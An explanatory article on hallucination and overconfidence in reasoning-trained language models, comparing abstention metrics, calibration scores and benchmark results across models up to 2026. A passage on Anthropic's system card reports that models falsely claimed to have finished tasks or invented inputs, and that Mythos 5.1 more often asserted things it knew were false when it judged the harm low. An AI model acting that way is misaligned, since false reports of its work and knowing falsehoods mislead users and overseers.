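# Overconfidence and hallucination in reasoning-trained language models

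## What do hallucination, overconfidence and reasoning training mean?

Large language models are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They will answer a question on almost any subject, but some of the answers are false. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a typical case in which the company's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a colleague's doctoral dissertation, and it confidently gave three different titles, all wrong.

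Reasoning models are a newer kind of language model that writes out a chain of thought before answering. In this intermediate text, which can run to thousands of words, the model tries approaches and checks its work. Developers train models to do this by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. These models are much better than their predecessors at mathematics and programming, but whether they are more reliable about facts is disputed. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) starts from two conflicting findings. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its reasoning model R1 did better on a test of factual questions, while OpenAI found that its o3 model hallucinated more.

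A second dispute concerns overconfidence. A model is overconfident when the confidence it expresses exceeds its accuracy, for instance when it gives 90% confidence for each of a hundred answers and only sixty are right. Unlike a hallucination, which is a single false statement, overconfidence shows only over many answers. Vocabulary is part of the problem in both disputes. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) complain that many tests either don't specify which kind of hallucination they cover or classify the kinds inconsistently.

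### How developers make a reasoning model

The first stage is pretraining, in which the developer trains the model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. Most of what the model can recall about the world comes from this stage, as do many of its errors. OpenAI explains that the text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model learns only what fluent writing looks like. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows patterns, but a pet's birthday doesn't, so if the date wasn't in the training text, the model can only produce a plausible one. Hallucination therefore begins before reasoning training. Identifying what reasoning training adds or removes requires comparing a reasoning model with its backbone, the non-reasoning model from which the developer started.

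DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a minimal version of the next step. The company gave a pretrained model problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and the model attempted each problem 16 times. Software compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the submitted code against test cases. In mathematics, a match earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. A second, equally weighted reward went to attempts that set out their reasoning in the required format. The training algorithm, GRPO, scored each attempt against the others for the same problem and made the better ones more likely. Nobody graded the reasoning itself. A reward that depends only on the final answer is called an outcome reward. After 10,400 training steps, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought had also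 grown much longer, although the training did not directly reward length.

That model, R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. For R1 itself, DeepSeek fine-tuned the pretrained model on several thousand written-out solutions before any reinforcement learning, a step called a cold start. R1-Zero generated the original solutions, DeepSeek kept those with correct answers, and human annotators and another model rewrote them in a more natural style. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning, another round of supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, and a second stage of reinforcement learning that included general requests. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the dominant way to train today's reasoning models.

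Developers can also use a cheaper method, distillation, in which they train a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the reasoning text of a stronger one. The distilled model often gets no reinforcement learning of its own. DeepSeek released several small models made this way. People call these reasoning models too, so a finding about "reasoning models" may cover models trained in quite different ways.

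*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly documented models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, relies on a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a function that checks the answer.

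The checker limits what developers can train on. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because they were too hard to check automatically. Its reasoning problems consisted of 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 logic puzzles. Another 66,000 general prompts included factual question answering, creative writing and role-play. Models trained on rankings of responses provided the reward for these prompts, without checking responses against a known answer. DeepSeek used the general prompts only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage. About 75% of the 800,000 fine-tuning examples were mathematics or code. The overall mix leans heavily towards formal problems, although the science questions do draw on factual knowledge.

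Hallucination, on the other hand, concerns facts, such as who won an award or what year a court decided a case. More reasoning can expose an error in a calculation because everything needed to check it is already on the page. It may also help a model recall a date it has learned, but it cannot supply one that was never in the training text. Improvement in mathematics is therefore little basis for predicting how factual accuracy will change, and *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* treats whether the gains transfer as an open question for the same reason.

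### What counts as a hallucination

A factual hallucination is a false statement of fact that a model presents as true. The cleanest way to look for one is to ask a closed-book question, which the model must answer from memory, without a search engine or documents.

Much of the older research on hallucination studied models' failure to stick to a source document. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary which claims that American regulators rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when its source article reports that they approved it in 2019. A reader can catch that error by checking the article, without knowing anything about vaccines. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) calls such errors faithfulness hallucinations and distinguishes them from factuality hallucinations. One can occur without the other. In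 an example from Bang and colleagues, a user supplies a document which claims that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars and asks where, according to the document, the games were held. The answer "Paris" is factually correct but unfaithful to the document.

Errors of logic are a separate kind of error, in which a chain of thought contradicts itself or draws a conclusion that does not follow. They can occur even when the model states every fact correctly. For example, a model might correctly recall that a composer was born in 1810 and died in 1849, but subtract wrongly and conclude that he lived to 49. A closed-book test would mark this answer wrong just as it would an error of memory, so scores on such tests can reflect some failures of reasoning as well as failures of memory.

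Bang and colleagues instead define hallucination as inconsistency with the training data or the user's input, which they distinguish from factual error. After the 2024 Paris games, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 might still name Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics. Under their definition, that answer is outdated but not a hallucination. The distinction is useful to developers because they can correct outdated answers by giving the model newer information. It is hard for outsiders to apply because few people can inspect a commercial model's training data. The main factual benchmarks only compare the model's answer with a reference answer.

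### Three rates, two rankings

A model that lacks an answer need not invent one. It can abstain, which means that it declines to give a specific answer, for example by writing "I don't know". Once abstention is possible, there is no longer a single natural way to turn wrong answers into a rate. Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *i* the number of incorrect ones and *a* the number of abstentions. The error share divides wrong answers by all the questions asked:

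$$\text{error share} = \frac{i}{c+i+a}$$

The error rate on attempts leaves out the abstentions:

$$\text{error rate on attempts} = \frac{i}{c+i}$$

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, leaves out the correct answers instead. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, also count partially correct answers, *p*, and define their hallucination rate as

$$\text{Omniscience hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

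Take two invented models and 100 questions, with no partial answers.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error share | Error rate on attempts | Omniscience hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30/100 = 30% | 30/90 = 33% | 30/40 = 75% |
| Model B | 20 | 35 | 45 | 35/100 = 35% | 35/55 = 64% | 35/80 = 44% |

Model A has a better error share than Model B and a much better error rate on attempts, but a far worse Omniscience hallucination rate. Of the 40 questions Model A failed to answer correctly, it gave a false answer to 30, whereas Model B abstained on more than half of its 80. If Model B also abstained on ten of the questions it got wrong, it would have 25 wrong answers and 55 abstentions. Its error share would fall to 25%, below Model A's, with no change in either model's knowledge, and its error rate on attempts would still be 56%.

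A model can give fewer wrong answers overall than another model but be wrong more often when it attempts an answer. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found that Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku answered 19.6% of all questions wrongly, compared with 60.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the models attempted an answer, Haiku was wrong 79% of the time and GPT-4o was wrong 62% of the time.

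The error share is the number of wrong answers a user can expect per hundred questions. The error rate on attempts is the chance that an answer the model has given is wrong. The Omniscience hallucination rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it does not have the right one, so it is the closest of these rates to a measure of guessing. Each rate can mislead without the accuracy beside it, since a model that abstained on every question would have an error share and an Omniscience hallucination rate of zero.

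### The main factual benchmarks

SimpleQA, built by Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, is a test of 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Any answer that contradicts the reference is incorrect "even if the contradiction is hedged", so a model gets no credit for expressing doubt unless it declines to answer. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's own models was wrong, which makes error rates on SimpleQA much higher than a user would see in ordinary conversation. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) criticized the original set for incorrect labels, unbalanced topics and near-duplicates, and published a cleaned set of 1,000 questions.

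PersonQA is OpenAI's set of questions about people, based on publicly available facts. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) and *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), the safety reports that accompanied those models, give an accuracy and a "hallucination rate" for both PersonQA and SimpleQA, but no formula. The o1 card lists a SimpleQA hallucination rate of 0.60 for the small model o1-mini. Wei and colleagues found o1-mini wrong on 63% of all SimpleQA questions and on 89% of those it attempted, which indicates that the card's rate is the error share, meaning wrong answers as a share of all questions. The PersonQA figures are probably error shares too, because they appear in the same table under the same label.

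*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) tests reading comprehension with about 95,000 questions written by trivia enthusiasts and paired with documents. Researchers now often ask the questions without the documents, as a closed-book test. The original scoring scheme has no separate grade for abstention, so unless a study adds one, "I don't know" counts the same as a wrong answer.

AA-Omniscience, from Jackson and colleagues, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and says that abstaining is better than being wrong. Each response is graded as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted, and only incorrect answers count as hallucinations. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the total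 number of questions and multiplied by 100. Abstentions count as zero, and a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth of 36 at launch. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so figures from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* are not comparable with earlier ones.

### Where to read a model's confidence

These benchmarks record whether a model answered and whether it was right. To study overconfidence, researchers also need a numerical measure of the model's confidence. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) collects 27 methods for obtaining one and sorts them into three families.

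The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model. Verbalized confidence is a probability, or a phrase expressing its degree of certainty, that the model writes alongside its answer. For SimpleQA, researchers asked for a best guess and a confidence percentage, using a prompt shown in OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024). Researchers can also use phrases such as "probably" by mapping them to numbers, as in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026).

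Another family of confidence measures uses the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token as it writes. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter it picks can serve directly as its confidence. For longer answers, standard options include the product of the token probabilities and their geometric mean, which corrects for length. If an answer consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.71.

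In the last family of methods, researchers put the same question to the model many times, with some randomness in the sampling, and count how often the most common answer comes up. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times, so an answer that appeared 70 times would have a confidence of 70%.

Some confidence measures combine these families. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the token probabilities of the digits in the stated confidence, not those of the answer. Its agreement measure finds the most common answer among the samples, then averages the confidence stated in the samples that gave it. Readers who see only the label "self-consistency" would expect a count of matching answers instead.

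These readings can disagree because each has a different weakness. A stated percentage is generated text, and a model can produce "95%" out of habit. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-trained models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time whether they are right or wrong. The spread of the same models' token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones considerably better. But token probabilities depend on wording, so a model may look unsure of an answer that it never varies because it divides its probability between "New York" and "New York City". Agreement among samples avoids this problem if the researcher merges equivalent answers, but it cannot expose an error that the model makes every time.

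Token probabilities are harder to interpret in reasoning models because the chain of thought has usually stated the answer before the final answer begins. If the chain concludes that the year was 1912, the probability of the tokens "1912" in the final answer will be close to 1, even if a second run would have concluded that it was 1915. The token probability then mostly measures how firmly this one chain reached its conclusion. Repeated sampling captures the variation between chains but takes many times as much compute.

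Published comparisons have not settled which way of measuring a model's confidence is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists one in which verbalized confidence did better than sampled probabilities, one in which token probabilities did better for less common questions, and one in which agreement did better than verbalized confidence. It then shows that the ranking can change depending on how the methods are compared, even when the answers are identical. Anyone who claims that a kind of training makes models "overconfident" therefore needs to specify how confidence was measured.

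### How to score confidence

Good confidence estimates have two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination means that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the *N* answers into groups with similar confidence. In each group *b*, containing *n_b* answers, they take the gap between the fraction right and the average confidence, and then average the gaps, weighted by group size:

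$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

The best possible expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. The result depends partly on how answers are grouped, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same group cancel out. Since ECE ignores the direction of the gap between confidence and accuracy, an underconfident model can score as badly as an overconfident one.

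The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(p_j-y_j)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and better calibration and better discrimination both lower it. The score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. If an answer has probability *q* of being right, stating a probability *p* brings an expected penalty of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². This penalty is smallest only when *p* equals *q*, so overstating and understating confidence both increase it.

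AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Some papers multiply all these scores by 100, so an AUROC of 0.84 appears as 84.

Two more invented models, C and D, each answer the same ten questions, and each gets the same six right.

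| Answer | Outcome | Confidence of C | Squared gap, C | Confidence of D | Squared gap, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 2 | Right | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 3 | Right | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 4 | Right | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 5 | Wrong | 90% | 0.81 | 60% | 0.36 |
| 6 | Right | 70% | 0.09 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 7 | Right | 70% | 0.09 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 8 | Wrong | 70% | 0.49 | 60% | 0.36 |
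| 9 | Wrong | 70% | 0.49 | 60% | 0.36 |
| 10 | Wrong | 70% | 0.49 | 60% | 0.36 |

Model C is overconfident. It gives half its answers with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, a gap of 10 points. It gives the other half with 70% confidence and gets 40% right, a gap of 30 points. Its ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.20. Model D gives every answer with 60% confidence and gets 60% right, so it has a perfect ECE of 0. D's Brier score is also slightly better, at 0.24 compared with 0.25 for C.

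But Model D's confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check, because every pairing of a right answer with a wrong one is a tie, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Model C has 24 such pairings. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 of them, the wrong one in 2, and 10 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

Model C's fault is also easier to repair. On these ten answers, replacing its "90%" with 80% and its "70%" with 40% lowers its ECE to 0 and its Brier score to 0.20, which is better than D's, and leaves its AUROC at 0.71. Relabelling can't help D, because it gives every answer the same confidence, which holds no information about which answers are wrong. The small models in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* come close to having both faults, since their stated confidence is nearly the same for every answer and is near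 the top of the scale.

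## Have newer reasoning models hallucinated more than older ones?

Some newer reasoning models have hallucinated more than older ones, but the published results show no steady trend. OpenAI's first reasoning models declined more questions than the conventional models before them. Its o3 and o4-mini models, released in April 2025, gave more false answers than the older o1. Five months later, OpenAI reported that a small GPT-5 model gave about a third as many false answers as o4-mini. Among the leading models of 2026, some almost never invent an answer when they lack the right one, while others do so most of the time. Much of this variation comes from how often a model declines to answer, not from how much it knows.

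### The first reasoning models declined more questions

In October 2024 OpenAI ran SimpleQA, without web browsing, on two reasoning models (o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini) and two conventional models (GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini). The small models got fewer questions right than the large ones, which OpenAI thought was probably because small models contain less knowledge about the world. Both reasoning models declined to answer more often than the conventional ones. OpenAI suggested that they may use their reasoning to detect when they lack an answer, where another model would make one up.

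Wei and colleagues' error rates for the same benchmark imply that o1-mini declined to answer about 29% of the questions and GPT-4o only about 2%. Yet the two models gave nearly the same number of wrong answers, because o1-mini got only about 8% of the questions right, while GPT-4o got nearly 40%.

OpenAI included most SimpleQA questions only if GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 had answered them incorrectly, which favours the reasoning models in this comparison. This rule raised GPT-4o's error share and probably lowered its abstention rate, since questions it declined to answer were less likely to qualify. It had no such direct effect on o1-preview or o1-mini. The choice of questions may therefore explain some of the gap in abstention, but the results don't show how much.

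OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it because the o1 models differed from GPT-4o in more than their ability to reason. OpenAI may also have trained them to decline more readily. If reasoning alone made models better at identifying questions they can't answer, later reasoning models should have declined at least as often as the o1 models, but the next two declined less often.

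### o3 and o4-mini answered more and got more wrong

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini, and compared both with o1 on SimpleQA and PersonQA, its set of questions about people. OpenAI reported the percentages of right and wrong answers in this table. The other columns are calculated from these rounded figures, so they may be off by a point or two.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Error rate on attempts | Omniscience hallucination rate |
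|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% | 30% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% | 80% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% | 75% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 48% | 83% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 51% | 100% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 80% | 99% |

The arithmetic assumes that OpenAI's accuracy and hallucination rate are both shares of all the questions asked. In the system card, however, OpenAI describes PersonQA as measuring accuracy "on attempted answers". If both figures were shares of attempts, they would add up to 100%, but o1's PersonQA figures add up to only 63%. The obvious explanation is that o1 declined to answer the other 37% of questions. The SimpleQA figures for o4-mini also fit the assumption, since they add up to 99% and OpenAI later published an abstention rate of 1% for that model.

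On this assumption, o3 attempted about 92 of every 100 PersonQA questions and o1 about 63, with o3 giving 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. The hallucination rate doubled, from 16% to 33%, while o3 also had more knowledge, or at least declined fewer questions it could answer correctly. OpenAI similarly explained that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes more accurate claims and more false ones, but said it needed more research to understand the cause.

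How much of the rise in errors comes from willingness to answer depends on how o3 did on the 63 questions that o1 attempted. If it did exactly as well as o1 on those, all 17 additional errors would fall among the 29 questions that o3 answered and o1 declined. o3 would have got the other 12 (41%) right, and the whole increase in errors would come from answering more questions.

Suppose instead that the additional questions were no harder than the ones o1 attempted. At o1's error rate of 25%, o3's 92 attempts would produce about 23 wrong answers, 7 more than o1 gave. Greater willingness to answer would account for only those 7 of the 17 additional errors. The other 10 would come from o3 being less accurate when it answered.

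The first account is probably closer to the truth. A model that declines some questions usually declines the ones it is least likely to get right, so the 29 additional questions were probably harder than average. But o3 may also have corrected some of o1's errors and introduced others, and the totals wouldn't show this. Deciding between the accounts would require the results for each question, including how o3 answered the ones o1 declined.

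Willingness to answer explains much less of o4-mini's wrong answers. It attempted 21 more PersonQA questions than o1 but got 11 fewer right and 32 more wrong. OpenAI had expected a poor result, reasoning that smaller models have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more.

On SimpleQA the change from o1 to o3 was smaller, and OpenAI called it minor. Per hundred questions, o3 attempted 9 more than o1, and gave 2 more right answers and 7 more wrong ones. The extra attempts succeeded less often than those on PersonQA, perhaps because o1 was already attempting 91% of the questions and had declined only those it was least able to answer.

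### The ranking depends on the definition

On PersonQA, o1 had the lowest error share of the three models, followed by o3 and then o4-mini. The error rate on attempts gives the same order. But o3 ranks last under the definition Jackson and colleagues used for AA-Omniscience, which measures false answers as a share of all questions the model didn't answer correctly. Out of every 100 questions, o3 failed to answer 41 correctly and gave false answers to 33 of those, a rate of 80%. o4-mini failed on 64 and gave false answers to 48, a rate of 75%. (These rates count every response that was neither right nor wrong as an abstention, since OpenAI did not report partial answers.) So o3 was more accurate than o4-mini, but slightly more likely to give a false answer when it didn't give a right one.

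Whether a user should have preferred o1 or o3 depends on the cost of a wrong answer. Give each right answer one point, each abstention zero, and each wrong answer a penalty of *k* points. Moving from o1 to o3 on PersonQA gains 12 points and loses 17*k*, so o3 comes out ahead only if

$$12 > 17k, \quad\text{that is,}\quad k < 0.71$$

Someone collecting ideas to check later may well set the penalty below 0.71, while a journalist who might print a false claim about a living person would set it far higher. AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1, which would give o1 a score of 31, o3 26 and o4-mini −12.

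The doubled hallucination rate in the April results is also limited evidence about reasoning models in general, because the baseline was another reasoning model. Wei and colleagues had found that GPT-4o, a conventional model, answered 60.8% of SimpleQA questions incorrectly. o3 was wrong less often, on 51%, though the choice of questions puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage here too.

### A small GPT-5 model reversed the trend

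In September 2025 OpenAI published SimpleQA results for gpt-5-thinking-mini, a small reasoning model in its GPT-5 family, and the older o4-mini. gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the other 52%. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. o4-mini looks slightly better if accuracy is the only measure.

Per hundred questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini attempted 51 fewer than o4-mini, and gave 2 fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones. If o4-mini had declined 51 of its 99 attempts at random, it would have lost about 12 right answers. The newer model therefore declined mostly questions that o4-mini got wrong, so it must have had some information about which of its answers were unreliable. This calculation may overstate how well it chose which questions to decline. If it could have answered more questions correctly than o4-mini, its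 abstentions may have lost it more than 2 right answers.

It still often misjudged when to answer. It attempted 48 of every 100 questions and got 26 of those wrong, an error rate on attempts of 54%, compared with 76% for o4-mini. The Omniscience hallucination rate fell much further, from 99% to 33%, because that metric gives credit for each question the model declined.

These results weaken OpenAI's April explanation that smaller models hallucinate more because they have less knowledge. Both models in the September comparison are small and have about the same accuracy, but one gave nearly three times as many false answers. A model's knowledge limits how many questions it can answer correctly, but doesn't determine whether it guesses or abstains on the rest. OpenAI made a similar point in September with the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no knowledge of the language can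 simply answer "I don't know", whereas a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

OpenAI used the comparison to argue that tests that count only right answers encourage guessing. It also wrote that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than earlier models, "especially when reasoning", but still hallucinated.

OpenAI's published SimpleQA results for o4-mini changed from 20% right and 79% wrong in April to 24% and 75% in September. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, so the standard error of a score near 20% is only about 0.6 percentage points, and chance is unlikely to explain the change. OpenAI may have tested a different version of o4-mini or run the test differently. It warned in the April card that figures for models already in service come from their latest versions and can differ from those published at launch. Differences of two or three points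 between releases, such as the SimpleQA accuracy of o1 and o3, are therefore weak evidence that the models differ, but the change from 75% wrong to 26% is far too large to explain this way.

### High accuracy and frequent guessing in 2026

According to OpenAI, some models were already scoring close to 100% on simple tests such as SimpleQA by September 2025. AA-Omniscience is harder. Another advantage is that an outside company runs it on models from many developers.

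GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in spring 2026, gave more correct answers on this benchmark than its competitors, but it also gave more wrong answers and abstained less often. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later showed a similar pattern. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Fable 5 had the highest accuracy and Omniscience Index of any model tested, but ranked only 15th for avoiding hallucination.

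A model can lead the index and still guess often, because the index counts right answers as well as wrong ones. Let *A* be the model's accuracy and *H* its Omniscience hallucination rate, both as fractions. The model fails to give a right answer to a fraction 1 − *A* of the questions, and gives a wrong answer to a fraction *H* of those, so

$$\text{Omniscience Index} = 100\,\bigl[A - H(1-A)\bigr]$$

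A hypothetical model with 65% accuracy and a 60% hallucination rate would score 65 − 21 = 44 on the index. A much more cautious model with 30% accuracy and a 20% hallucination rate would score only 30 − 14 = 16. As accuracy rises, there are fewer questions left for the model to hallucinate on, so a high hallucination rate lowers the index less.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers its next release, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. On closed-book questions, Mythos 5.1 declined even less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net accuracy score was slightly below that of Mythos 5, within the error bars, and above that of every other Claude model. If the net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, as on AA-Omniscience, the similar scores imply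 that about half of the extra attempts were right, a little better than the 41% that o3 achieved on its net additional attempts.

Anthropic reported that the same model, Mythos 5.1, was less likely than earlier Claude models to invent inputs it had not been given or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low. Describing the model as simply hallucinating more or less would hide these opposite changes.

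### OpenAI's figures for GPT-6

OpenAI changed its test for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI measured how often each model made any factual error in its response and how often it repeated the flagged error. Astra made "substantially fewer factual errors" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the flagged ones. Later that month, OpenAI reported similar improvements for two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, over their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

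These conversations are closer to ordinary use than trivia questions are, but they are a biased sample. OpenAI warns that error rates on them are much higher than in everyday use. The sample also puts older models at a disadvantage, because each conversation was included after some earlier model made a mistake in it. A new model with the same overall error rate would tend to make its mistakes in other conversations and so do better on these. How much this affects the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how many of the flagged errors came from that model or from closely related models that made the same mistakes.

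The improvement was greatest at the lowest reasoning settings, where the models generate the least reasoning before answering, so longer chains of thought are unlikely to be the main cause. Better pretraining, or training that changed how the models answer with little reasoning, would fit the pattern better.

A table of alignment results in OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". These scores probably measure false claims that the models make about their own abilities, rather than the share of their factual answers that are false. The same post describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" of such claims and says that Astra is three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make them. The two scores in the table differ by a factor of 2.9, which suggests that they come from this evaluation. A model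 would fail such a test by wrongly claiming that it can open a file, but not by giving the wrong birthplace for a composer.

OpenAI also changed the figure after publishing it. In the *Fortune* article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) tracked the changes through archived copies of the announcement. On the afternoon of 3 September, the page listed Astra's rate as 4.2%. By 5:20 p.m., OpenAI had changed it to 2% and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's listed rate from 12.2% to 9.4%. It had restored both original numbers by the following evening.

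An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the software around it and which run the company reports. That explanation is reasonable for a score near 50%, but a shift of about two points halves a rate of 4.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford criticized the system card for giving "barely any details about the evaluation" and omitting even the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside the company can calculate how much of the change might be due to chance. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised that scores shifted around a launch, but he wanted companies to report what had changed in the test when they revise a number.

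### Gemini 4 and the revised AA-Omniscience

The latest results on a common test are from version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, dated October 2026. Artificial Analysis reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at its "High" setting, has the lowest hallucination rate of any model, 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon, also at "High", is next at 11%, then Command A+ at 14%. Carbon also has the highest index score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%.

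The index formula gives the missing figures for two of these models. Carbon's index of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and gave no full answer to more than a third. Fable 5.1, at its "Max" setting, had an accuracy of 68% and an index of 46, so it answered about 22% of all the questions incorrectly. Its hallucination rate was therefore 22/32, or about 69%.

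| Model | Accuracy | Error share | Omniscience hallucination rate | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |

Fable 5.1 and Carbon differ in much the same way as o3 and o1. Fable 5.1 gave about 9 more right answers per hundred questions than Carbon, and about 17 more wrong ones. It would be the better choice only if the penalty *k* used above were less than about half the credit for a right answer. But Carbon got more than half of the questions right while giving few wrong answers, so a model can evidently know a great deal without guessing often.

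Argon is not among the top three on the index, so its score can't be above 46. Combined with its 4% hallucination rate, this puts its accuracy below 50%, well short of Fable 5.1's. It answered roughly 2 to 4% of all questions incorrectly, only one to three percentage points less than Carbon. Most of the difference between the two models' hallucination rates comes from how they handled questions they couldn't answer.

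Even if developers trained their models on the leaderboard's published questions, memorization can't explain much of the ranking. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private, and across 86 models the scores on public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991. On average, models scored 0.2 points higher on the private questions. Some of the answers credited to Fable 5.1 may not be its own, because Artificial Analysis tested it with a "default fallback", in which another Claude model answers when Fable's safeguards block a question.

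These numbers aren't comparable with the earlier ones for GPT-5.5 or Claude Fable 5, because version 1.1 removed easy questions, which lowered accuracy and the index for most models. The hallucination rate should change less for a strong model, since correct answers don't count toward it, but it can still change for a model that got some of the removed questions wrong. A fair comparison of an older model with Gemini 4 requires scores from the same version.

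### Why successive releases can't isolate reasoning training

Developers change many things between models. o4-mini is smaller than o1, and OpenAI cited size as a cause of the higher error rate. The training data changes too. Mythos 5.1 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, and a model trained on newer and better text may answer more questions without guessing more often. None of the companies published a version of its new model with the old data or the old size, so the effects of these changes have not been separated.

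How readily a model declines to answer is also partly the developer's choice. OpenAI states in its Model Spec, the published guidelines for how its models should behave, that expressing uncertainty is better than confidently giving information that may be wrong. A company can train for this behaviour more or less strongly in each release. The difference between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini could come from such a decision, from a change in reasoning training that improved the model's judgement of its own knowledge, or from both.

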